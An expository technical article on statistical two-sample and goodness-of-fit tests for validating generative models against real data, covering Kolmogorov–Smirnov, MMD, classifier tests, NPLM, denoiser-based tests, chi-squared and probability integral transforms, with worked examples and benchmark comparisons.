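# Two-sample tests and model-based goodness-of-fit tests for generative models

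## Two ways to ask whether a model matches the data

A generative model is a program that learns a probability distribution from examples and then produces new examples of the same kind, such as images, sentences or records of particle collisions. Two kinds of statistical test can check such a model against real data. A two-sample test compares the model's outputs with real data points. A model-based goodness-of-fit test compares the real data with the model's probabilities, or with a quantity derived from them, and doesn't require generating any outputs. Both ideas are much older than modern generative models. Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov worked out the best-known examples in the 1930s.

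The check matters most when people want to use generated data in place of real data. Particle physicists, for instance, train generative models to replace slow simulations of collisions and detectors. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, point out that physicists can often trace a classical simulation's errors to a particular approximation in the theory, but a trained network has no built-in diagnostic of what it is missing.

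We have m real data points, drawn independently from an unknown distribution P, and a model with distribution Q, and we want to know whether P equals Q. Agreement on a few summary statistics doesn't establish that they are equal. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models in Science*, illustrate this with three distributions that have the same mean and the same variance along each axis but plainly different shapes.

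### A small test from start to finish

Suppose a hospital has a model that generates artificial patient records, and each record has a probability of exactly one half of describing a woman. The hospital draws 20 real records and finds that 15 describe women. The difference could mean that the model doesn't match the data, or it could be due to chance.

The claim under test, that the real share is also one half, is the null hypothesis. The tester then needs a test statistic, a number computed from the data that tends to grow as the data depart from the null hypothesis. Here it can be the distance between the number of women and 10, which is 5. If the null hypothesis were true, 4.1% of such draws would give a distance of 5 or more (the chance that 20 tosses of a fair coin give at least 15 heads or at most 5). This is the p-value, the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least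 as extreme as the observed one. Before looking at the data, the tester chooses a level, often 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below that level. The chance of rejecting a correct model is therefore no higher than the level.

Power is the chance of rejecting a wrong model, and it depends on how wrong the model is. If 70% of the hospital's patients are women, this test rejects the model only 42% of the time. If 80% are, it rejects the model 80% of the time. With 100 records instead of 20, the power against a true share of 70% rises to about 98%. So a test that fails to reject may have had too little data, and *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes more generally that tests of this form can detect a deviation but cannot establish that the model and data agree.

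For a whole distribution, the null hypothesis is P = Q, and the alternative is that P and Q differ in any way. If both distributions were fully known, the most powerful test would use the ratio of the data's likelihoods under the two, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But this ratio needs both densities, as *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) notes, and P is unknown. No single test is best against every possible P, so Kansal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics*, look for a set of tests that together cover the failures they expect.

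### What the test takes from the model

The hospital's test used a probability of one half, read directly from the model. Suppose instead that the model only produces records. The hospital generates 20 of them, and 10 describe women. It must now compare 15 women in 20 real records with 10 in 20 generated ones. To do so, it pools the 40 records, 25 of which describe women, and considers every way of splitting them into two groups of 20. In 19% of the splits, the groups differ by five women or more, so the p-value is 0.19 and the test does not reject the model. The real data and the model are the same as before, but the test now has to allow for chance variation in the generated records as well as in the real ones.

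A two-sample test compares m real data points with n generated ones. A model-based goodness-of-fit test instead uses the m real data points and a function that the tester can compute from the model's distribution Q. *On the Optimality of Gaussian Kernel Based Nonparametric Tests against Smooth Alternatives* (2019) covers both problems under their traditional names, where "goodness-of-fit" means checking one sample against a distribution specified in advance and "homogeneity" means checking two samples against each other.

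The function can be the probability of a data point (for continuous data, its density), the cumulative probability up to a value, or the score, which is the gradient of the log density with respect to the data point. The score is useful because some models supply it and no usable probability. An energy-based model, for example, assigns each data point x an energy E(x) and defines the density as

q(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

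where Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible data points. In high dimensions nobody can compute that integral. But log q(x) = −E(x) − log Z, and since Z does not depend on x, it disappears from the gradient. The score is just −∇E(x). Tests built on the kernel Stein discrepancy, a measure of how far data depart from a model, use Q only through this gradient.

Which tests are open to a tester therefore depends on the type of model.

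| Model | Samples | Probability or density | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Yes, one token at a time | Exact | No ordinary gradient, since text is discrete |
| Normalizing flow | Yes | Exact | Exact, by differentiation |
| Energy-based model | Through slow simulation | Known up to the constant Z | Exact |
| Diffusion model | Yes, over many steps | A bound, or a numerical value at high cost | Approximate, learned in training |
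| Variational autoencoder | Yes | A lower bound | Not directly |
| Generative adversarial network | Yes | None | None |
| Closed service that returns only outputs | Yes | None | None |

The exact entries come from how the models are built. A language model computes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities. A normalizing flow transforms random noise into data through an invertible function, so the density of a data point can be computed from the density of the corresponding noise and how much the function stretches or squeezes space there.

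A variational autoencoder also turns noise into data, but without an invertible map, so computing a data point's probability would require integrating over every noise value that might have produced it. Training instead maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the gap between this bound and the true log-likelihood equals the error of the encoder, an auxiliary network that estimates the noise behind each data point. This makes the bound awkward to use for testing, because a low value may mean that the model gives the data point a low probability, or only that the encoder's estimate is poor.

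Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, are the hardest to classify. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* lists them with the variational autoencoder as models with an approximate likelihood. Diefenbacher and colleagues say they have an exact likelihood formula, but it requires integrating along the whole path from data to noise, which they call intractable in practice. The amount of computation depends on the method. According to *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025), the standard bound takes hundreds to thousands of passes through the network for a single data point. For continuous flows, a closely related family, *FALCON* (2025) gives the number of evaluations as the number of integration steps times the dimension of the data. At its figure of about 200 steps, one data point with 100 coordinates needs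 about 20,000 evaluations.

Likelihoods for flow-based models are getting faster to compute. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* trains a model to produce samples and likelihoods together in a few steps, and *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (2026) compresses both into a single network evaluation. But the fast likelihood is a learned estimate, so a test that uses it may reject because the estimate is inaccurate, even when the samples match the data.

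Adversarial networks don't allow this choice, because they define no explicit density. They learn to turn noise into data that a second network cannot distinguish from real data. Researchers call such models implicit. Bischoff and colleagues put energy-based models in the same class, since their likelihood can't be evaluated either. That grouping is too coarse for choosing a test, because only the energy-based models have a score.

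### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in both forms

For a single numerical variable, such as a patient's age, one classical test exists in both forms, so a tester can see exactly how much is lost by using samples from the model instead of its probabilities.

Let F(x) be the share of the m real data points that lie at or below x. Plotted against x, it is a staircase that climbs by 1/m at each data point. Let G(x) be the probability under Q of a value at or below x. The model-based form of the test uses the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

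D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|.

For any continuous Q, the distribution of D under the null hypothesis depends only on m. If x comes from Q, then G(x) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and replacing every data point x by G(x) leaves D unchanged. One table of thresholds therefore works for every continuous Q. Birnbaum (1952) computed such a table in *Numerical Tabulation of the Distribution of Kolmogorov's Statistic for Finite Sample Size*. For large m the 5% threshold is about 1.358/√m, which gives 0.1358 at m = 100. Birnbaum's exact value is 0.1340, so a test using the approximation rejects a correct model slightly less than 5% of the time.

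In one of Birnbaum's examples, the hypothesis is that 40 observations come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/√6. The largest gap between the curves is about 0.13. The threshold for 40 observations is 0.2101, so the test does not reject the hypothesis.

Now suppose that nobody can compute G and the tester has n generated samples. The two-sample form replaces G with a second staircase, the share of generated samples at or below x. Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values…*, gives Smirnov's large-sample formula for this case: the probability that √(mn/(m+n)) · D reaches a value c is close to 2exp(−2c²), with further terms that are negligible here. Setting this to 5% gives c = 1.358 again, and the threshold for D becomes

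1.358 · √(1/m + 1/n).

With m = 100 real data points and n = 100 generated ones, the rejection threshold is 0.192. It falls to 0.142 with 1,000 generated samples and to 0.1365 with 10,000, which is within about half a percent of the 0.1358 that applies when the tester knows G itself. An observed gap of 0.16 would therefore lead to rejection with G known or with 10,000 generated samples, but not with 100. Generated samples are usually easy to produce, so in one dimension a tester who has only samples can do nearly as well as one who knows G. With 100 real data points, however, generating more samples cannot bring the threshold below 0.1358.

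These formulas are approximations and can be poor with small samples. Viehmann quotes the statistician J. L. Hodges, who in 1957 found Smirnov's formula "highly inaccurate" for samples of 12 points against samples of 13 to 18. If P = Q, every ordering of the pooled real and generated points is equally likely, so the exact p-value is the fraction of orderings with a gap at least as large as the observed one. Three real and three generated points have 20 possible orderings, and only two of them separate the groups completely, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1 and the test can never reject at the 5% level. Reshuffling the pooled points gives a version of the test that is exact at any sample size. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) proves that this version also has high power once the true gap between the cumulative curves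 of P and Q exceeds a multiple of 1/√m + 1/√n, plus a smaller correction.

The test only works on data with a natural order, which images and texts lack. Its thresholds also assume that Q was fixed before the tester looked at the data, a condition that *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (2026) stresses for goodness-of-fit tests of this type. A model fitted to the same 100 points will tend to lie closer to them than the true distribution does, so bad models will pass at the usual threshold. Testing on real data kept out of training avoids this.

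### Misleading names, and scores without error rates

Physicists often use "goodness-of-fit" for procedures that are two-sample tests by the definition used here. Kansal and colleagues describe their framework as "two-sample goodness-of-fit testing". In *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025) call their method a goodness-of-fit approach because it aims to check data against a reference distribution, with a large simulated sample standing in when that distribution has no formula. Their method trains a classifier to tell two sets of samples apart. They applied it to normalizing flows without using the flows' exact densities, which were available. The results differed depending on whether they treated the true distribution or the model as the reference, but both versions compared samples with samples.

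A method is a two-sample test if it would run unchanged with a file of the model's outputs in place of the model, whatever it is called.

Many published evaluations of generative models don't use a statistical test. The Fréchet Inception Distance, for years the standard score for image generators, measures the distance between two Gaussian distributions, one fitted to an image classifier's internal features for real images and the other to its features for generated images. Lower scores are better, so it can rank models. But Kansal and colleagues note that its estimates from finite samples are biased and that it assumes the features are Gaussian. Even two batches of real images get a score above zero, so a score of 5 alone doesn't show whether the model is wrong or the batch was small.

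To get an error rate, the tester must know how the score varies when the null hypothesis is true. Cappelli and colleagues estimate this by computing their statistic many times between pairs of sets drawn from the reference distribution. To get the p-value, they count the null scores at least as large as the observed score, add one, and divide by the total number of null scores plus one. With 99 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The same procedure would turn the Fréchet Inception Distance into a two-sample test, if there are enough real images for the repetitions.

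## Two-sample tests: comparing generated samples with real ones

Cappelli and colleagues got their error rate by comparing many pairs of samples from the reference distribution, which takes far more real data than most testers have. Testers usually shuffle the labels "real" and "generated" among the points they already have instead, and recompute the statistic after each shuffle, as the hospital did with its 40 records. This works with any statistic, so two-sample tests differ mainly in which one they use. Most current tests either average the similarities between points or train a classifier to tell the samples apart.

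### The maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two data points are. If the model is right, a real point should be about as similar to the generated points as to the other real ones. For real points x₁, …, xₘ and generated points y₁, …, yₙ, the standard estimate combines three averages:

MMD² ≈ mean of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + mean of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2 × mean of k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

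The first two averages leave out the similarity of each point to itself, which makes the estimate unbiased. Over repeated samples, it averages to the true squared MMD, which is zero when P = Q, so a single estimate can be negative. The two samples can have different sizes.

Suppose the hospital compares lengths of stay. Four real patients stayed 1, 2, 3 and 4 days, and four generated ones stayed 5, 6, 7 and 8 days. Take the kernel k(x, y) = 2^(−|x − y|), so that similarity halves with each extra day between two stays. Of the six pairs of real patients, three are one day apart (similarity 1/2), two are two days apart (1/4) and one is three days apart (1/8), so their mean similarity is 0.354. The generated stays have the same spacing, so their mean similarity is also 0.354. The 16 mixed pairs have a mean similarity of 0.110. The estimate is 0.354 + 0.354 − 2 × 0.110, or about 0.49.

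To interpret that number, we compare it with what chance would produce. There are 70 ways to divide the eight patients into two groups of four. The actual division gives the largest value, tied only with the division that swaps the two groups' labels. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, so the test rejects the model at the 5% level.

Shuffling controls false rejections for the same reason as in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If P = Q, the labels carry no information about the values, so all 70 labellings are equally likely and the actual one has a 2/70 chance of ranking in the top two, whatever the distribution. More generally, when P = Q, the actual labelling ranks in the top 5% at most 5% of the time, even with small samples or a poor kernel.

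With hundreds of points, there are too many labellings to try them all, so testers draw, say, 999 random shuffles and compute the p-value from them as Cappelli and colleagues do from their null scores. The argument requires independent points, so it fails if the real data include the same patient twice or if the model generates samples by a simulation in which each one resembles the last.

### What the kernel can detect

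The test keeps its level with any kernel, but its power depends on the kernel. With k(x, y) = xy for a single variable, the three averages estimate the square of the real mean, the square of the model's mean and the product of the two means, so MMD² is the squared difference between the means. A model with the right average stay but far too wide a spread would have an MMD of zero.

Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, use the kernel (x·y/d + 1)⁴, where d is the number of coordinates in the data, because it has no settings to tune. It is sensitive only to differences in the first four moments (means, variances, correlations and so on, up to fourth powers).

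A kernel is characteristic if the true MMD is zero only when P = Q. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) and Laplace kernels such as 2^(−|x − y|) are characteristic. With such a kernel, as both samples grow, the estimate for a wrong model approaches a positive value, while the shuffled values shrink towards zero. The test's power therefore tends to 100% against every fixed alternative.

This guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data. With limited data, the test's performance depends heavily on the width σ. If σ is tiny, each point is similar only to itself, so all three averages are close to zero and noise dominates the estimate. If σ is huge, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2σ², and MMD² is approximately the squared distance between the means divided by σ². A test with a much too wide Gaussian kernel therefore compares only the means in practice, even though the kernel is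 characteristic. A common default sets σ to the median distance between the pooled points.

High dimension makes this worse. Suppose P is a standard normal distribution and the model is the same except that the mean of one coordinate is shifted by 1. In one dimension, the average squared distance is 2 between two real points and 3 between a real and a generated point. In 100 dimensions, the averages are 200 and 201, and individual squared distances have a standard deviation of about 28. The model's error is the same size, but it is harder to detect because the other 99 coordinates add variation to the distances.

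Better kernels can't remove the problem entirely. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) gives the best worst-case rate any test can achieve. With n points from each distribution, the smallest detectable difference between the densities shrinks like n^(−2s/(4s+d)), where s measures how smooth the difference is and d is the dimension. For s = 2, ten times as much data shrinks it by a factor of 2.8 in one dimension, 1.7 in ten dimensions and only 1.09 in a hundred. Tests on real images can do better than this suggests, because a model's errors tend to follow some pattern that a suitable statistic can exploit.

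### Combining kernels and learning them

The right kernel width isn't known in advance, so a tester can try several. But running ten tests at the 5% level and rejecting the model if any of them rejects would reject a correct model too often. MMDAgg, a widely used aggregated test, runs MMD tests with many kernels on all the data and rejects if any of them rejects, but it uses a stricter level for each test. It uses a second set of resampled values to find the least strict levels that keep the overall rate of false rejections at 5%. MMD-FUSE instead combines the statistics for the different kernels into one number, then tests that number by shuffling the real and generated samples together.

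English and colleagues measured the difference this makes on images of handwritten digits, reduced to 49 pixels. One sample of 200 images contained all ten digits. The other 200 came from a pool that lacked some of them, like the output of a model that had failed to learn those digits. The table gives the share of 1,000 repetitions in which each test rejected at the 5% level.

| Test | All even digits missing | 4, 6 and 8 missing | 6 and 8 missing | Only 8 missing |
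|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian kernel, median width | 25% | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| One Gaussian kernel, width chosen on half the data | 42% | 9% | 10% | 5% |
| MMDAgg | 100% | 59% | 25% | 9% |
| MMD-FUSE | 100% | 62% | 31% | 10% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of single kernels. The single-kernel tests scaled every pixel by its own median difference, with a floor of 0.0001, and pixels near the edge are almost always black. With the median width, a faint mark in one of these pixels is enough to make two images count as completely dissimilar. The last column doesn't depend on this detail. It shows that with 200 images on each side, even the tests that combine kernels would nearly always fail to detect that a model never draws an 8.

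A tester can also learn the kernel from the data. The usual method is to split both samples in half, choose the kernel using one half of each, and run the test on the other halves. The tester picks the kernel's width, or trains a neural network whose features go into the kernel, to maximise the ratio of the estimated MMD to its standard deviation. Without the split, the kernel would be tuned to separate the actual labels, so the test statistic would tend to be higher for them than for shuffled labels even if both samples came from the same distribution. Repeating the tuning for each shuffle would also avoid this problem.

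Learning a kernel requires data, and it can fail. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on mixtures of two Gaussians in ten dimensions that differ only in how two of the coordinates are correlated. With 4,000 points from each distribution, MMDAgg rejected 70% of the time, a Gaussian kernel with a learned width 49%, and a neural-network kernel 31%. The neural-network kernel's rejection rate varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points, so the network seems to have detected the difference in some runs and missed it in others.

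### Classifier tests

If P = Q, no classifier can tell real points from generated ones better than by guessing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this into a test for samples of equal size:

1. Label the real points 0 and the generated points 1, and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train any classifier on the training set.
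4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare the accuracy with 50%.

Under the null hypothesis, each held-out prediction is a fair coin toss, so the accuracy over N held-out points is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4N). For N = 1,000, the standard error is 1.58 percentage points. An accuracy of 53% is 1.9 standard errors above chance and has a one-sided p-value of about 0.03, so the test rejects the model at the 5% level.

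Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the approximate power. If the classifier's expected accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power at the 5% level is

Φ((ε√N − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal probability. For a classifier whose expected accuracy is 53%, this gives about 15% with 100 held-out points, 60% with 1,000 and 98% with 4,000. The formula makes the trade-off plain: points moved into the training set may raise ε, but they lower N.

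Accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD value. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of one half plus half the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If a classifier's expected accuracy is 53%, the probabilities of some event under P and Q therefore differ by at least six percentage points. The largest difference may be greater, since another classifier might be more accurate. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians, where the best possible accuracy is 65%, but their neural network scored about 50% when it had too few samples or too few hidden units. A tester can therefore help a model pass by deliberately training a poor classifier.

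The opposite problem appears with images. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian and a mixture of 20 Gaussians to handwritten 1s. The mixture's images looked better, but a strong classifier distinguished each model's images from the real ones with 100% accuracy on about 4,000 held-out points. When accuracy is 100% for both models, it shows that both are wrong but not which is better.

Accuracy also discards information, because a confident prediction counts no more than a guess. In one experiment by English and colleagues, the "real" images were all 3s, and in the other sample a tenth of the 3s were replaced by 8s. With 200 held-out images on each side, a classifier that recognised every 8 would get 220 of 400 right, or 55%, which is only two standard errors above chance. Yet all twenty 8s are in the second sample, which would happen about once in a million random shuffles of the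 labels. The accuracy test, with a network trained on another 200 images per side, rejected only 8% of the time. A variant that averages the classifier's raw scores instead of counting correct answers rejected 12% of the time. On the ten-dimensional mixtures, with 2,000 held-out points per side, the variant reached 55%, compared with 40% for the accuracy test.

### The New Physics Learning Machine

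The likelihood ratio would be the ideal statistic if both densities were known, and a classifier can estimate it. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of real and generated points and gives the correct probability c(z) that a point z is generated, then q(z)/p(z) = c(z)/(1 − c(z)), where q is the density of the generated points and p is the density of the real ones. The New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM), which physicists developed to search collider data for unexpected particles, builds its statistic from the logarithm of this ratio. Cappelli and colleagues applied NPLM to normalizing flows.

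Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025), in *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, set out the steps. A classifier made of weighted Gaussian kernels learns a function f(z) ≈ log q(z)/p(z). With the real data as the reference, the test statistic is

t = 2 [ Σ f(yⱼ) − (n/m) Σ (exp f(xᵢ) − 1) ],

where the first sum runs over the generated points and the second over the real ones. If f were exactly the log ratio, the first sum would be the log likelihood ratio of the generated points. The second sum would then average to zero, because the ratio q/p has a mean of one under P. Its job is to prevent cheating. Adding a constant c to an f of zero raises the first sum by nc but also costs n(exp c − 1), which is never smaller.

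Unlike the classifier test above, NPLM computes t on the same points it trained on, so f fits some of the noise and t tends to be positive even when P = Q. Repeating the same training and evaluation on many pairs of samples from the reference distribution corrects for this, because it inflates the null values too. Grossi and colleagues did this 10,000 times for their artificial distributions and 1,000 times for particle data. They also tuned the classifier's settings on reference data alone, so that the settings weren't fitted to the model under test.

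### A benchmark with controlled errors

To compare such tests, Grossi and colleagues started from a reference distribution and distorted it by a known amount ε. They used seven kinds of distortion, such as moving the means, weakening the correlations or adding noise to every value. For each test they searched for the ε at which the average statistic over 100 repetitions reached the 5% rejection threshold. At that point the test rejects roughly half the time, so a smaller ε means a more sensitive test. The distributions included Gaussians and Gaussian mixtures in 5, 20 and 100 dimensions, with 10,000 to 100,000 points per sample.

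Besides MMD with the fourth-power kernel, they tried the bias-corrected Fréchet distance between fitted Gaussians and three statistics built from one-dimensional comparisons. Mean KS averages the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic over the coordinates. Sliced KS averages it over random directions. Sliced Wasserstein also averages over random directions, but it uses the average distance that the points of one sample must move to match the other. The 2025 study added NPLM. The table gives the results for a mixture of five Gaussians in 20 dimensions with 50,000 points per sample.

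| Test | Means shifted by up to ε | Fraction ε of each coordinate shuffled | Noise of standard deviation ε | Time for 10,000 null values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KS | 0.0048 | Not detected | 0.0075 | 3 minutes |
| Sliced KS | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.16 | 8 minutes |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.19 | 6 minutes |
| Fréchet distance | 0.058 | 0.0055 | 0.18 | 47 minutes |
| MMD, fourth-power kernel | 0.044 | 0.017 | 0.44 | 3.9 hours |
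| NPLM | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | 0.037 | 17 hours |
| Exact likelihood ratio | 0.00021 | Not available | Not available | Not given |

Shuffling each coordinate separately weakens the correlations but leaves each coordinate's distribution unchanged, so mean KS has no power to detect it. Mean KS takes little compute, yet it beats NPLM by a factor of five on added noise, which Grossi and colleagues attribute to the mixture's several peaks. This advantage disappears on plain Gaussians. On those, in 20 dimensions with 20,000 points per sample, NPLM was the most sensitive test for all seven kinds of damage, and the Fréchet distance, which was designed for Gaussians, most often came second. The MMD results apply to only one kernel, which isn't characteristic, and the benchmark leaves out Gaussian kernels and MMDAgg.

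The exact likelihood ratio detects shifts twelve times smaller than NPLM does. It uses the density of the real data as well as the model's probabilities, so the gap doesn't measure what a tester gains by knowing the model's probabilities alone.

In Grossi and colleagues' tests on simulated particle jets, with 90 features and 20,000 jets per sample, NPLM came last of six methods when they raised every value to a power slightly below one. It needed ε = 0.059 to detect the change, against 0.017 for mean KS. This contradicts their conclusion that NPLM ranked best or second best in every scenario, although they acknowledge that its advantage shrinks in high dimension, as one would expect of a method built on Gaussian kernels.

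With three summary features per jet, NPLM reportedly detects a shift of 0.00005 standard deviations, while the next best test detects only shifts of at least 0.019. This result also needs care, because the difference between the means of two samples of 20,000 points each has a standard error of 0.01 standard deviations, 200 times the shift. The test therefore can't be responding to the change in the means as such. Perhaps the features have very narrow spikes that even a tiny shift would move out of alignment, or perhaps repeated resampling from one finite data set left a pattern that the classifier could learn.

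### Tests built on denoisers and generative paths

Two papers from October 2026 take the methods behind diffusion models and use them for testing. English and colleagues train two denoisers, one on half of the real data and one on half of the generated data. Each network receives a data point with Gaussian noise added and estimates the original. For every held-out point, the test adds noise, lets both networks reconstruct the point, and computes

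score = (squared error of the network trained on generated data) − (squared error of the network trained on real data),

averaged over many noise levels. Real points should tend to have positive scores and generated points negative ones. The statistic is the difference between the average scores of the two groups, and shuffling the held-out labels gives the p-value without any retraining.

They prove that P = Q exactly when the two ideal denoisers agree at even one noise level. The ideal denoiser determines the gradient of the noisy data's log density, which in turn determines the noisy density. For a fixed amount of noise, only one original distribution can produce that density. Real networks only approximate the ideal denoiser. This can reduce the test's power, but it can't increase false rejections, because shuffling is valid for any networks trained on separate data.

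On the 3s contaminated with 8s, with 200 training and 200 held-out images per side, the method's best version rejected 67% of the time. The strongest competitor, an automated classifier test called AutoTST, reached 42%, and MMDAgg, which used all 400 images per side for testing, reached 31%. On the ten-dimensional mixtures, with 1,000 training and 1,000 held-out points per side, the best version reached 68% and the strongest competitor 46%. These comparisons slightly overstate the method's advantage, because it comes in four versions and the best one differs between data sets and even between sample sizes. On images of shoes, only one of the four beat MMDAgg at every sample size. A tester has to choose a version before seeing the result or account for trying all four.

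*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* describes a test that needs no training, so all the data can be used for testing. It pairs every real point with every generated point and forms two blends of each pair. One is three quarters real and one quarter generated, the other has the proportions reversed, and both have the same amount of random noise added. If P = Q, the real and generated points are interchangeable, so both blends have the same distribution. The test estimates the divergence between the two distributions, repeats this for other proportions and noise levels, and combines the results by their ranks among 1,999 shuffles.

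In the digit experiment above, this test rejected 77% of the time when 4, 6 and 8 were missing, compared with 59% for MMDAgg and 43% for a random-forest classifier. When only the 8s were missing, it rejected 12% of the time. So far the evidence comes from these 49-pixel images and a two-dimensional toy problem, and the paper leaves higher dimensions to future work.

### Where the samples differ

When a test rejects, most of these statistics also give a hint about what to fix in the model. MMD provides the witness function, which is a point's average similarity to the real sample minus its average similarity to the generated sample. In the hospital example it is 0.44 for a stay of one day, −0.44 for a stay of eight days and zero halfway between, so the model generates too many long stays and too few short ones. The kernel limits what the function can show. If the kernel is too wide, the function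 slopes smoothly from one mean to the other and hides any finer structure.

A classifier gives each held-out point a probability of being generated, and sorting by this probability shows which points have the highest values. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest also looking at which features the classifier relies on, using for instance the weights of a linear model or the feature importances of a random forest. Where NPLM's function f(z) equals 0.7, the model produces such points about twice as often as they occur in reality. The denoiser test scores each held-out point, so a tester can see which images contributed most to the rejection.

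The p-value applies to the whole comparison, so these hints don't have error rates of their own. Some points will get extreme scores by chance even when the model is perfect, particularly in NPLM, which scores the points it trained on. A pattern found this way is a new hypothesis to test on fresh data. If the suspicious images suggest that the model generates too few 8s, the tester can count the 8s in new real and generated samples, which is a simpler and usually more powerful test.

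## Tests that use the model's own probabilities

Counting 8s doesn't require any generated images if the model gives each digit a known probability, because the model's expected number of 8s among m real images is m times its probability of an 8.

### Observed and expected counts

Karl Pearson's chi-squared test, from 1900, makes this comparison for every category at once. Let qⱼ be the model's probability for category j, and let Xⱼ be the number of real data points in that category. The statistic is

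χ² = Σ (Xⱼ − mqⱼ)² / (mqⱼ).

Suppose the hospital's model puts 50% of patients in general medicine, 30% in surgery, 15% in maternity and 5% in psychiatry. Among 100 real records, the counts are 40, 31, 18 and 11. The four terms are 2.00, 0.03, 0.60 and 7.20, which add up to 9.83. If the model is right and no expected count is very small, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of categories, because the counts must add up to 100). The 5% threshold is 7.81, so the test rejects the model, with a p-value of 0.02.

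Psychiatry contributes most of the total, although its count is off by six patients and general medicine's by ten. Dividing by the expected count makes sense here, since small counts vary less by chance. But it works badly when a model has many very rare categories. If a model has 1,000 categories and 500 of them have a probability of one in a million each, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 400 records falls into a rare category even if the model is right. That one record adds about 2,500 to a statistic that is otherwise around 500. Keeping false rejections at 5% therefore requires a threshold near 3,000, which makes the test miss large errors in the common categories.

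*Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials* (2017) introduced a truncated statistic to deal with this:

T = Σ [(Xⱼ − mqⱼ)² − Xⱼ] / max(qⱼ, 1/K),

where K is the number of categories. A single record in a nearly impossible category now adds almost nothing, since 1² − 1 = 0, and the category matters only if several records fall into it. The maximum in the denominator limits how much even those can add. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, simulated 400 records from 1,000 categories with model probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. When the model was wrong mainly about the two most common categories, Pearson's test could have very little power, while the truncated test did well. When the model made all categories equally likely, the two performed about the same.

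Counting how often each category occurs requires categories that repeat, and long texts almost never do, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) note in *Model Equality Testing*. Continuous values don't repeat either, so the tester has to group them into bins. Diefenbacher and colleagues warn that the chi-squared value then depends on the choice of bins.

### Turning the data into uniform numbers

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins, and it can use a single table of thresholds because G(x), the model's cumulative probability at x, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the model is right. Replacing each data point x with G(x) is called the probability integral transform. *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026) describes the classical tests for one variable as different ways of checking uniformity after this transform. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov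 test uses the largest gap between the cumulative curves, the Cramér–von Mises test averages the squared gap, and the Anderson–Darling test also averages the squared gap but gives more weight to gaps where G(x) is near 0 or 1.

A histogram of the transformed values also shows what kind of error the model makes. If the real values tend to be larger than the model's, the histogram rises towards 1. If the model's spread is too small, the values pile up at both ends. For a normal model with half the true standard deviation, 41% of the values fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 10% for a correct model.

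For discrete data, G jumps, and G(x) can take only a few values. The remedy is to spread out each jump by adding a random fraction of the model's probability of x to its probability of a value strictly below x. In the hospital's first example, where the model gives men and women a probability of one half each, every man gets a random number between 0 and 0.5 and every woman gets one between 0.5 and 1. If 75% of the patients are women, three quarters of the numbers are between 0.5 and 1. Covington and Miller (2026) prove in *Order invariance of the generalized Rosenblatt transform on standard Borel spaces* that the output is uniform only if P = Q, so the added randomness never completely hides a difference between P and Q.

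In 1952, Murray Rosenblatt published a transformation for data with several coordinates. It replaces the first coordinate with its cumulative probability under the model, the second with its cumulative probability given the first, the third given the first two, and so on. If the model is right, each result is uniform whatever the earlier coordinates were, and therefore independent of them, so a data point with D coordinates becomes D independent uniform numbers.

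The tester has to check independence as well as uniformity. Suppose a model gets the distributions of age and length of stay right but treats the two as independent, when older patients actually stay longer. Both histograms of transformed values will be flat. The error appears only in the pairs, where high values occur together more often than they would if the two were independent.

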